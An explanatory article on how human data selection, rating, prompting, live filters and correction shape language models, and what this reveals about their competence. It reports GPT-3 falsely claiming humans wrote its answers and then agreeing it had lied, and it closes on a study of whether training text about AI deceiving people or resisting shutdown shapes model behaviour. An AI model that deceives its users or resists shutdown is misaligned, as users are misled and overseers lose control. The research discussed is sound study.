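# How Much Language Models Depend on Human Filtering and Feedback, and What This Reveals About Their Competence

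## How people shape a language model, and what competence means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Software picks a piece, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the answer is complete. ChatGPT and Claude work this way. They also depend on a great deal of human work. People choose the text a model learns from, write example answers for it to imitate, rate its outputs, write programs that check those outputs, word the prompts, throw away bad answers and correct the ones they keep.

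How much does each of these inputs contribute, and what does the need for them show about the model's own ability? People disagree widely about the second question. Some take the dependence as proof that the model understands nothing. Others think that people only bring out abilities the model already has, that feedback creates new ones, or that the competence belongs to people and model together. These questions are hard to settle partly because the labour people put in, the information it adds and the resulting reliability are different quantities, and a lot of one can come with very little of another.

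### Prediction and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first phase of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Predicting the next token well can be difficult. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. Predicting the rest requires the algorithm for long multiplication. A base model has had only this training. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, whether with example answers, ratings or automatic checks.

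Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra a probability of 80%, Sydney 15% and everything else 5%. Sampling means choosing the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the software will write Sydney about 15% of the time. Each later token depends on the text before it, so one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. This is the main reason the same question can get different answers.

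Users can often reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, yet the same prompt often gets different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, the number of other requests can therefore affect which one the software picks.

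### Base models and assistants

A base model continues a document, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares two models' responses to a prompt asking for an explanation of the moon landing, in a few sentences, for a six-year-old. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 after post-training, began to tell the story of people who went to the moon. GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction, since the prompt could easily have come from a list of exercises. It gives almost no evidence about whether GPT-3 had learned the facts of Apollo 11.

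How often this happens varies a lot between models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when the prompt was only the question, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when a template presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models answered 100% of the time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training text. If so, the line between a base model and an assistant is less clear than the definition suggests, because people can use the pre-training text to teach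 a model what it would otherwise learn in post-training.

### Where people enter

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a short program that calculates loan repayments. The first human contribution to the answer was made years earlier, by the people who wrote code, manuals and forum posts for other reasons and by the developers who decided which of those texts to keep. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It cleaned this data by removing duplicates and sorting documents with classifiers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in Anthropic's account of training for the November 2026 versions.

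People next write example answers for the model to imitate, which is called fine-tuning on examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind InstructGPT, describes how about 40 contractors, among other tasks, wrote the kind of answer a user would want. The resulting training set covered about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked the model's own outputs for another set of 33,000 prompts, and these rankings guided a further round of training. This is called training on ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers now let a model do the rating under principles that people have written, which is called AI feedback.

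People can give their opinion of a loan calculator that a model has written, but a program can also test it by running the code and comparing the repayments with known figures. When models are trained on checkable answers, people write the problems and the tests. The tests then determine which outputs are rewarded, however many there are, without further human attention.

The prompt is the last input a model receives before it answers. It includes the user's request and often a page of instructions that the user never sees, written by the company that runs the service. Prompting can even turn a pre-trained model into a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which researchers did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before each request.

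Live filters then control whether the answer reaches the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a request to Fable 5 touches certain topics, such as some areas of cybersecurity, the safeguards pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the redirected requests are harmless. Filters can also act on the output, like those OpenAI described in 2022 for detecting unsafe completions.

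After the model answers, the user may ask for the loan program again until there are five versions and keep the best one, or may find that it rounds the final payment wrongly and fix the line by hand. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) regard such review as a backstop and credit it for the wide adoption of coding assistants that are still imperfectly reliable.

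| Input | What people do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Supply content (writers) and choose among it (developers) | Before the answer |
| Example answers | Supply content | Before |
| Ratings | Choose among earlier outputs | Before |
| Automatic checks | Choose among earlier outputs, by way of a program | Before |
| Prompt | Supply content | Before |
| Live filters | Only block | Before or after |
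| Selection among outputs | Choose | After |
| Correction of finished work | Supply content | After |

To judge a model's ability, we need to know what people contributed to its output. A person who corrects an answer can supply everything that makes it right, so a polished final text is poor evidence of what the model can do. Someone who selects among the model's answers can only return one it produced. Raters also just choose, but their choices change the model, and so affect the answers it gives later.

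### Bits and KL divergence

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, and picking one of *n* takes log₂ *n* bits. So a rater who says which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, and less if the choice is predictable. If an observer could have guessed the choice with 90% confidence, it supplies about 0.47 bits on average.

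Ranking four answers means picking one of 24 possible orders, which conveys at most 4.6 bits of information. If the InstructGPT contractors had ranked exactly four outputs for each of their 33,000 prompts, all the rankings together would have held no more than about 151,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes, which is less than a small photograph takes up. The contractors would have had to read 132,000 outputs to produce those rankings, so hours of work are a bad guide to how much information a model has received from people.

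Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution *P* and an old one *Q* the formula is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A base model might answer some question one time in eight and otherwise continue with more questions. If post-training makes it answer every time, and changes nothing else about the answers, the divergence is log₂ 8, or three bits. If post-training makes it answer only half the time, the divergence is about 0.6 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report divergence in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

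Developers use KL divergence to limit how far training moves a model. Liu and colleagues write the usual objective in training on ratings as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, so a larger β penalises moving away more heavily. The rewards come from a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. Its predictions are accurate only for the kind of text it learned from, so the model being trained should not move too far from the reference. Training on checkable answers can omit the penalty (β = 0), because a rule that verifies a sum works equally well on unfamiliar text. KL divergence measures only how far a model has moved, so a model can move three bits and give worse answers.

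### Competence, performance and reliability

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarizes competence as a speaker's idealized knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as the constrained way that knowledge appears in actual use. More broadly, competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A system can perform well without competence or perform badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It argues that researchers who study language models look almost exclusively for good performance without competence.

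Like an anxious student, a language model can fail problems it is able to solve. Liu and colleagues found that one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 69% of the problems in a standard mathematics test when the prompt contained only the question. The same model solved none when they put the questions inside the conversation template from DeepSeek's work. Anyone who had tested it only with the template would have concluded that it could not do mathematics.

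One proposal for getting past such accidents is to look directly at the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that these probabilities are the natural place to look for a model's competence, if it has one, and that prompted behaviour is performance. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that a base model may be unable to reply in the format of a false-belief test, which probes whether someone can track another person's mistaken belief, but still give the right completion the higher probability. Users who can only send prompts can't use this method because they don't have access to the probabilities.

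A model that gets a task right once in fifty tries and one that gets it right forty-nine times can both do the task in some sense. Whether the weaker model's one success is evidence of competence depends on how often guessing would succeed. If the task is to pick one of fifty options, guessing would do just as well, but nobody writes a long, correct proof by chance, so even one success in fifty there is real evidence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) accounts for this by saying a model has a capability only when its average score, over many questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls an ability latent when prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent when only explicit training can supply it.

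Reliability is how consistently a system gives acceptable answers without anyone selecting among them, and the two models differ greatly in it. The definition specifies acceptable answers because a system can also fail consistently. Rabanser and colleagues, who split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0. The model that succeeds forty-nine times in fifty scores 0.92, and so does the model that fails forty-nine times in fifty, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. They tested 15 models with this measure, running each task five times, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so again.

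How useful each model is depends on whether a person or a program checks its output. Fifty independent draws from the weaker model contain at least one right answer about 64% of the time, which is valuable if the checker can recognise that answer and nearly worthless otherwise. The stronger model needs no help with a single question, but it will complete a job of fifty such steps without error only 36% of the time unless someone catches the mistakes.

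If the two models differ only in how often they answer correctly, the KL divergence between them is about 5.4 bits per question. Training that closes this gap would be elicitation, which means getting a model to show an existing ability more often or more reliably. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's training this way, saying it "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. Capability creation means enabling a model to do something it could not practically do before. A base model that is right once in a billion tries is only about 30 bits from always being right, but no one would find its right answer by sampling. Training that made that answer routine would count as creation, even though the base model already gave it a probability above zero.

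## The people who rate, correct and filter model outputs

About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT. OpenAI's projects can now include more than ten thousand, according to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Their work has different implications for a model's ability depending on whether they train the model or edit its answers.

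### A rating task at OpenAI

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system itself to describe the work of the project's hundreds of contractors. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation and a summary of what that user has asked about before. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies.

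Suppose a user asks whether their draft resignation letter is any good. One reply calls it perfect, and another points out that the second paragraph insults the manager. A contractor who has just written down that the user wants an honest opinion will probably prefer the second reply. Under OpenAI's guide, replies should be accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Contractors also mark down replies that are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users or agree with them too readily, and replies in which ChatGPT describes itself as if it were human. Picking the best of four replies supplies at most two bits of information. A written critique can supply far more, because the contractor can explain what is wrong with the others.

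OpenAI collects the ratings to improve later replies, and they do not change the answer the user already received. It hides usernames from the contractors and runs the text through a model that removes personal details, though it acknowledges that the model misses some.

Other developers do much the same. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses human review to improve its models, and Fortune (2025), reporting on Meta's contractors, calls the practice common in the industry. Stanford HAI describes a study of six developers' privacy documents, which found that all six train on users' chats by default and that some let people read the transcripts. At Google, Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, took a job in 2024 as a "writing analyst" and ended up rating summaries by the company's Gemini model and flagging violent and sexual material for removal. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing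 (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the Guardian report that tells her story.

### When the work adds little information

When a contractor uses AI to rate a model's outputs, the developer doesn't get the human judgement it paid for, even if the AI's rating is sensible. OpenAI's contractors aren't allowed to use AI in their work, and two of them told Cox that people had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor who had used it said "I just needed a little boost". Reviewers check contractors' work for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They can't use detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI developers, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

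Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about rating at random or deliberately choosing the worst answer, and doubted that this mattered much when hundreds of other people were rating too. A rough calculation suggests that it could. Suppose honest raters pick the better of two answers 75% of the time. Each choice then provides about 0.19 bits of information about which answer is better. If one rater in ten always picks the worse answer, the group is right only 67.5% of the time, and each choice provides about 0.09 bits. The developer gets less than half the information for the same wages. Collecting several ratings of each pair can make up for the loss, but this takes more labour.

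Ordinary working conditions can have a similar effect. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Both groups campaign on these issues, and the 160 workers may not be typical, but people will make more mistakes when they have to judge unfamiliar subjects in too little time.

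### From cheap labelling to paid experts

In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI bought labelling from Sama, an outsourcing firm whose Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, as TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120 to help train models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) takes these rates from a Bloomberg report and adds that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

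Developers need experts because some faults are harder to recognise than a rude reply. Identifying an unenforceable contract clause, for example, takes a lawyer. Low-paid labelling has continued alongside the expert work. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that data labellers in Kenya often earn a few dollars a day.

Mercor's revenue gives an idea of the size of the market. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that first-half revenue came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information published the figures in July, according to a Chinese-language summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) traces them to fundraising material. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors,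 or roughly $410 million in those six months. In November it raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the usefulness of AI is limited by the human expertise behind it.

Foody sells human expertise, and the revenue doesn't establish the claim. It doesn't even show how much labour was bought, since $410 million buys about 27 million hours at $15 an hour but only 2.4 million at $170. Some of the money also pays for evaluation, in which experts measure how good a model is without changing it.

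Rising pay for experts is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that models depend on people more than they used to, or that models have become good enough that only specialists can still find their mistakes. To learn how the experts' work affects a model's ability, someone would have to train the same model with and without that work and compare the results. Mercor itself is preparing for its market to change. According to 茄子, the company expects developers of foundation models to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. In July it announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that builds simulated software in which models can practise tasks with less need for human ratings.

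### How live filters work

Sama's workers labelled text to train a program to recognise similar text. From November 2021 OpenAI sent the firm tens of thousands of snippets, many describing sexual abuse, murder or self-harm in graphic detail. One worker told TIME of recurring visions after reading one snippet, and called the experience "torture". In February 2022 Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

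Developers use labels like these to train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Training software gives the classifier a snippet, compares its output with the worker's label and adjusts its internal numbers to make that label more probable. After many repetitions, the classifier can score text that no worker has read. For example, it might give a chatbot's reply a 93% probability of being violent. If the score is above a limit the developer has chosen, the user gets a refusal instead of the reply. OpenAI wanted the Kenyan workers' labels for a detector of this kind inside ChatGPT.

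Some current filters redirect requests as well as block them. Claude Fable 5's safeguards, for example, can pass a request to a weaker model. If a user's conversation is flagged for safety review, Anthropic may use it to train the models that its safeguards team relies on. OpenAI and Anthropic have also described software that looks for patterns of misuse across many requests from business customers without anyone having to read them.

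Filters make the replies that users see safer on average without improving any individual reply. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful replies and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 replies, it will block 95 harmful and 999 harmless ones, so most users who get a refusal have lost a harmless answer. Only about one in 20,000 of the replies that get through is harmful, which makes the service more reliable in that respect, but the model still writes exactly what it wrote before. A classifier that detects violence won't catch a mistake in a loan calculation. When a filter hands the request to a second model, the user gets an answer, but that answer is evidence only of what the second model can do.

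The labels can also affect what a model itself generates. TIME notes that OpenAI's detector could help remove toxic text from the training data of future models. A model trained on less toxic text should produce less of it, even with the filter switched off.

### Did people rewrite GPT-3's answers overnight?

In March 2022 Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, concluded that OpenAI's contractors were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. His article in Mind Matters, *The AI Illusion* (2022), begins with questions that GPT-3 had answered badly in January. Asked four times that month whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with your eyes closed, GPT-3 gave four contradictory answers, including a question about whether the user owned a television. In March it gave the same sensible warning twice. Smith had meanwhile read OpenAI's statement that about 40 contractors labelled data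 for InstructGPT, and he took this to mean that they were correcting the answers.

To test the idea, Smith put new questions to GPT-3 on 18 March and repeated them the next day.

| Question | Answer on 18 March | Answer on 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| Use random numbers to grade students? | No definitive answer | No, grade on performance |
| Start a campfire with a match or a bat? | Depends on the situation | A match |
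| Predict presidential elections with random numbers? | No definitive answer | No |
| Does sour milk improve grape juice? | Not sure | No |
| Should a quarterback lie down before throwing? | No easy answer | No |

Smith also changed the wording. On 19 March GPT-3 chose a match over a bat, but when Smith asked whether a box or a match is better for starting a fire, it still answered that this depends on a number of factors. This was a sensible test because an editor who corrects one answer leaves the answers to similar questions unchanged, whereas training tends to change those too.

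Katyanna Quach, a reporter at The Register, asked OpenAI about the claim. A spokesperson replied that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then wrote "I was mistaken", but was still puzzled about how the answers had improved overnight.

Chance alone is a poor explanation of Smith's results, though many people who discussed the case attributed it to random sampling. GPT-3's answers did vary a good deal. One user who repeated the campfire question got several answers recommending a match and others allowing either a match or a bat. But if GPT-3 hedges with probability *p* on both days, the chance of a hedge on the first day and a straight answer on the second is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one in four. For all five questions in the table, it is at most one in 1,024. Smith may have reported the most striking cases, which would make the coincidence less remarkable,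 but he also said that repeating these questions on the same day produced no variation.

A change of model fits the changed answers better than human editing does. OpenAI offered an older version, text-davinci-001, and a newer one, text-davinci-002. A reader who compared them on Smith's questions found that the older version's answers matched those of 18 March and the newer version's matched those of 19 March. *Soylent AI is…people!*, Mind Matters' follow-up to Smith's article, mentions that text-davinci-002 was the default. If Smith's requests went to the older version on one day and the newer one on the next, many answers would have changed at once without anyone editing them. The improvement since early January has a similar explanation, because OpenAI made InstructGPT its default at the end of that month.

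Smith's results contain further evidence against the idea that editors changed the answers. Several questions he had not asked before, such as whether holding your ears helps you climb a rope faster, got the same new advice that it was "worth a try". By 28 March the question about grades was also getting a hedged answer again, and it would be odd for an editor to restore the hedge. A single switch between two models doesn't explain that reversal either, so part of the episode remains unclear.

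*Soylent AI is…people!* tried to settle the matter by asking GPT-3 whether humans or AI were answering. GPT-3 replied that humans were, and later that they chose and adjusted prewritten responses. In the same conversation it agreed that it had lied. Holloway (2023) reports a similar "admission" from ChatGPT. Such replies are poor evidence because a language model generates them like any other text. People wrote most of its training data, and a person asked this question would answer "human". The follow-up nevertheless concluded from the conversation that any understanding an AI system shows must come from a human somewhere in the system.

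Live editing is also impractical for a service as large as ChatGPT, which Cox says has more than 900 million users. If each user sent one message a week, and 10,000 contractors each spent 40 hours a week editing, each contractor would have to handle a message every 1.6 seconds.

### Changing a model and editing its answers

People sometimes write or edit text that readers believe a machine wrote. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data labeller, had a second job as the human behind supposed AI sex bots. Koebler describes how Asia exchanged messages with lonely strangers, using personas that an algorithm assigned him. In 2020 the Guardian published an essay with a headline that credited a robot with writing all of it, but The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) pointed to an editor's note that disclosed a lot of human help.

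One way to tell such cases from training is to ask what would happen if the people involved stopped working. Asia's "bots" would stop replying, but a model trained on contractors' ratings would keep answering as before, because training has already changed the numbers it uses to compute its answers. Anyone can confirm this by running a Llama or Qwen model on a private computer with no connection to the developer.

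An answer from a trained model is therefore evidence about the model, even if the model could not have given that answer before the training. Smith was right that human work helped make March's answers different from January's. But the contractors had done that work beforehand, on other prompts, and its effects carried over to questions they had probably never seen. GPT-3's trouble with the box and the match suggests that those effects did not carry over to everything.

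## Choosing the text a model learns from

A language model trains on trillions of words before a contractor rates its first answer. Developers choose those words from far more text than anyone could read. For the Olmo 3 models, for example, they started with 252.6 billion web documents, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need about 80,000 years. People therefore write rules, choose examples and pick tests, and programs decide which documents to keep.

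### From web crawl to training set

Most developers keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes all the text used to train its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how that text was prepared. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the public web.

| Step | Who or what decides | Documents left | Share of the crawl |
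|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the text from web pages | A program | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Remove spam, repetitive or non-English pages, and very short or long ones | Rules and limits that people set | 38.7 billion | 15% |
| Remove exact copies | A program | 12.8 billion | 5% |
| Remove near-copies and repeated passages | A program, with a similarity limit that people set | 9.7 billion | 4% |
| Balance topics and favour high quality | Small trial models and a classifier | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

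The rules are crude. One deletes lines with phrases such as "items in cart", and the limits on length alone removed 103 billion documents. Running this step over the whole crawl cost about $11,300 in computer time. The table overstates the loss, because three-quarters of the documents that passed the rules were copies or near-copies, and deleting a copy loses nothing as long as another copy stays.

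In the last step, programs sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. Ettinger and colleagues then trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of topics, and measured how well each one predicted the right answers to test questions. They fitted a formula to these results and used it to choose the final blend, which contains much more science and software than the web does. Within each topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

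People chose the test questions, and those questions determined the blend of topics, so nobody directly decided that software should get more space than fashion. Ettinger and colleagues score these tests in bits per byte, which measures how much of the right answer a model fails to predict, so lower is better. On code, models trained on the natural mixture of topics scored 0.592, compared with 0.535 for a blend chosen for general questions and 0.481 for one chosen for code questions.

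Web pages make up 76% of the final 5.9 trillion tokens, and most of the rest is academic PDFs, code and mathematics. Human annotators had a more direct role with the PDFs. They helped decide which kinds of document people had never meant to publish, such as bank statements, and models then found such documents.

### How a few examples become a filter

The quality classifier is trained much like the violence detectors that OpenAI built from Kenyan workers' labels, but its labels cost far less. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used about 400,000 documents, half of them "good" and half a random sample of the web. A document counted as good because it came from one of two collections, and nobody judged the documents one by one. The first collection, OpenHermes 2.5, contains instructions and answers that language models wrote. The second comes from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit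 forum for simple explanations. It includes only the answers with the most votes, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), so the forum's voters unknowingly helped choose training text.

A simple program learns from these examples which words and pairs of words are typical of the good documents. It is fast enough to score billions of pages, and Li and colleagues kept the 10% with the highest scores. The labels contain at most 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, and they helped filter a collection of 240 trillion tokens.

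Ideally, a page's score is

$$s=\frac{p_{\text{good}}}{p_{\text{good}}+p_{\text{web}}}$$

where the two quantities are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and on the ordinary web. If it is three times as likely among the good examples, it scores 0.75. A page can therefore score well because it is unlike the ordinary web, even if it is not very typical of the good examples either. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested the effect of this by training small models on stricter and stricter selections. The models generally got better at a school science test, but with most sets of good examples they eventually got worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The classifier was useful mainly because it removed bad pages, and it reproduced the taste of whoever chose the examples only loosely.

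People's direct judgements of quality may not be a better guide, since Li and colleagues found that they had only limited value for identifying good training text. Many developers now use a language model to judge quality instead. In *Gaperon* (2025), a large Llama model rated documents as low, medium or high quality, and a small classifier learned to copy its ratings. Human judgements can still help developers choose which model to use. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compares models by how closely their rankings of documents match those of human annotators in 35 languages.

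### Filtered and unfiltered text compared

DataComp-LM is a contest in which researchers propose different training sets and then train the same model on each, so any difference in the results comes from the text. Its main score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), adding the classifier to rule-based filtering raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2. Better software for extracting text from web pages, which involves no judgement of quality, made a slightly bigger difference, raising the score from 20.7 to 24.1.

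The choice of good examples mattered more for a model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 41.0 when the examples came from OpenHermes and Reddit but only 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. A model of the same size scored 36.9 when trained on web text that had been cleaned by rules and stripped of duplicates but not filtered by a quality classifier, so filtering with a plausible set of examples can be worse than using no classifier. Li and colleagues also tested FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages. After 280 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu got 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, while the model trained on their own selection got 51%.

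More recent work confirms that selection helps and refines the method. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models of Google's Gemma 3 design on 172 billion tokens and found that filtered text beat a random sample across eight tasks. Ettinger and colleagues compared strict cut-offs with their own method, which repeats the best pages and keeps many ordinary ones. On code, their method scored 0.719 bits per byte, compared with 0.880 for the best cut-off (lower is better).

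All these experiments trained models with a limited amount of computation. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested filtering when computation is plentiful. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text, and trained models on each version over many passes. The smallest models did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, models did best with the unfiltered text after enough training. They were tested on how well they predicted three cleaner collections of text, so their advantage was not just in predicting low-quality text.

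Quantity is part of the explanation. The strictest filter left only 14 million tokens, which a model soon gets through. But training on all the text also worked better than training on the half that another filter kept, and large models could even learn from text that looks worthless. Mohri and colleagues added twice as many extra web pages, each with its words in random order, and a model with 330 million parameters still improved. Shuffling a page that contains "The capital of France is Paris" destroys the sentence but keeps "France" and "Paris" on the same page.

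Filtering seems mainly to save computation, since a large enough model can learn as much or more from the raw text. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens would beat training on text selected by a standard rule-based filter only at about 10³⁰ calculations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. They extrapolated from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and nobody has tested the estimate at anywhere near 10³⁰ calculations.

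### When models learn from their own output

Developers also train models on synthetic text, which is text written by a model. The best-known danger is model collapse, a loss of quality that can occur when each model learns from the previous model's output.

Suppose 100 documents each state a different fact. A model learns all the facts perfectly and writes 100 new documents, picking a fact at random each time. Some facts come up more than once and others never do, so on average the new documents contain 63 of them. A second model trained on the new documents can't learn the missing 37. If it writes 100 documents in the same way, about 47 facts remain, and after ten rounds about 16 remain, even though no model has made a mistake.

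In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that repeated training of this kind degraded OPT-125m, a small language model. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to three kinds of error. One is the chance loss in the example above. The other two occur when a model is too limited to represent its training text or learns it imperfectly.

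The simplest remedy is to keep the original 100 documents in the training set, so that no fact can disappear. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, review several papers in which accumulating data, or mixing in real data, kept the errors under control. Using more documents in each round also helps. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) shows that in a process like the one above, the number of rounds until only one fact remains grows in proportion to the number of documents in each round. It concludes that total collapse poses almost no threat at present, though rare facts can disappear much sooner.

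Another remedy is to check the synthetic data and discard what fails. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without checking, the digits degraded badly. With a checker rejecting the poor ones, the digits became about as clear as those from a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. The generator improved because each of the checker's yes-or-no decisions brought in up to one bit of information from outside the loop. In their mathematical analysis, random errors average out as accepted examples accumulate, but the checker's errors recur in every round, so the model ends up reproducing the checker's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

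Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger of model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start a collapse, and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided the information in that output comes from stable sources.

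The kind of synthetic text used in training seems to matter a lot. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds, web pages rewritten by a model and textbook chapters a model composed from keywords. Training on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages gave no such advantage, and training only on the generated textbooks did notably worse than training on web text. The study tested a single round of training on synthetic text, so its results can't rule out gradual damage over many rounds.

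Developers rarely train models in a closed loop like the one in the Nature experiment, though the hazard it showed is real. In Olmo 3's second stage of training, about 58% of the 100 billion tokens were synthetic. Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate sources in short training runs before using them. One source consisted of multiple-choice questions that a model had written from Reddit discussions. They kept it because a run with half its text from this source scored three points higher on MMLU than a run on web pages alone. They rejected most parts of another synthetic collection because natural text gave better results.

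This worked without anyone reading the synthetic questions, which suggests that the checker need not be human. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a checked selection of synthetic data beat even the full human-written set. But the checker does need information that the generator lacks. A program that runs code has this information, while a tired contractor judging an unfamiliar subject may not. People are still involved indirectly, because they wrote the exam questions used to judge whether Olmo 3's sources were any good.

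### Does the text shape later conduct?

Training text includes a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models pick up this behaviour. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. For two of the models, they added synthetic stories, news articles and papers in which AI systems behaved badly or well. These made up about 1% of the training text. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations.

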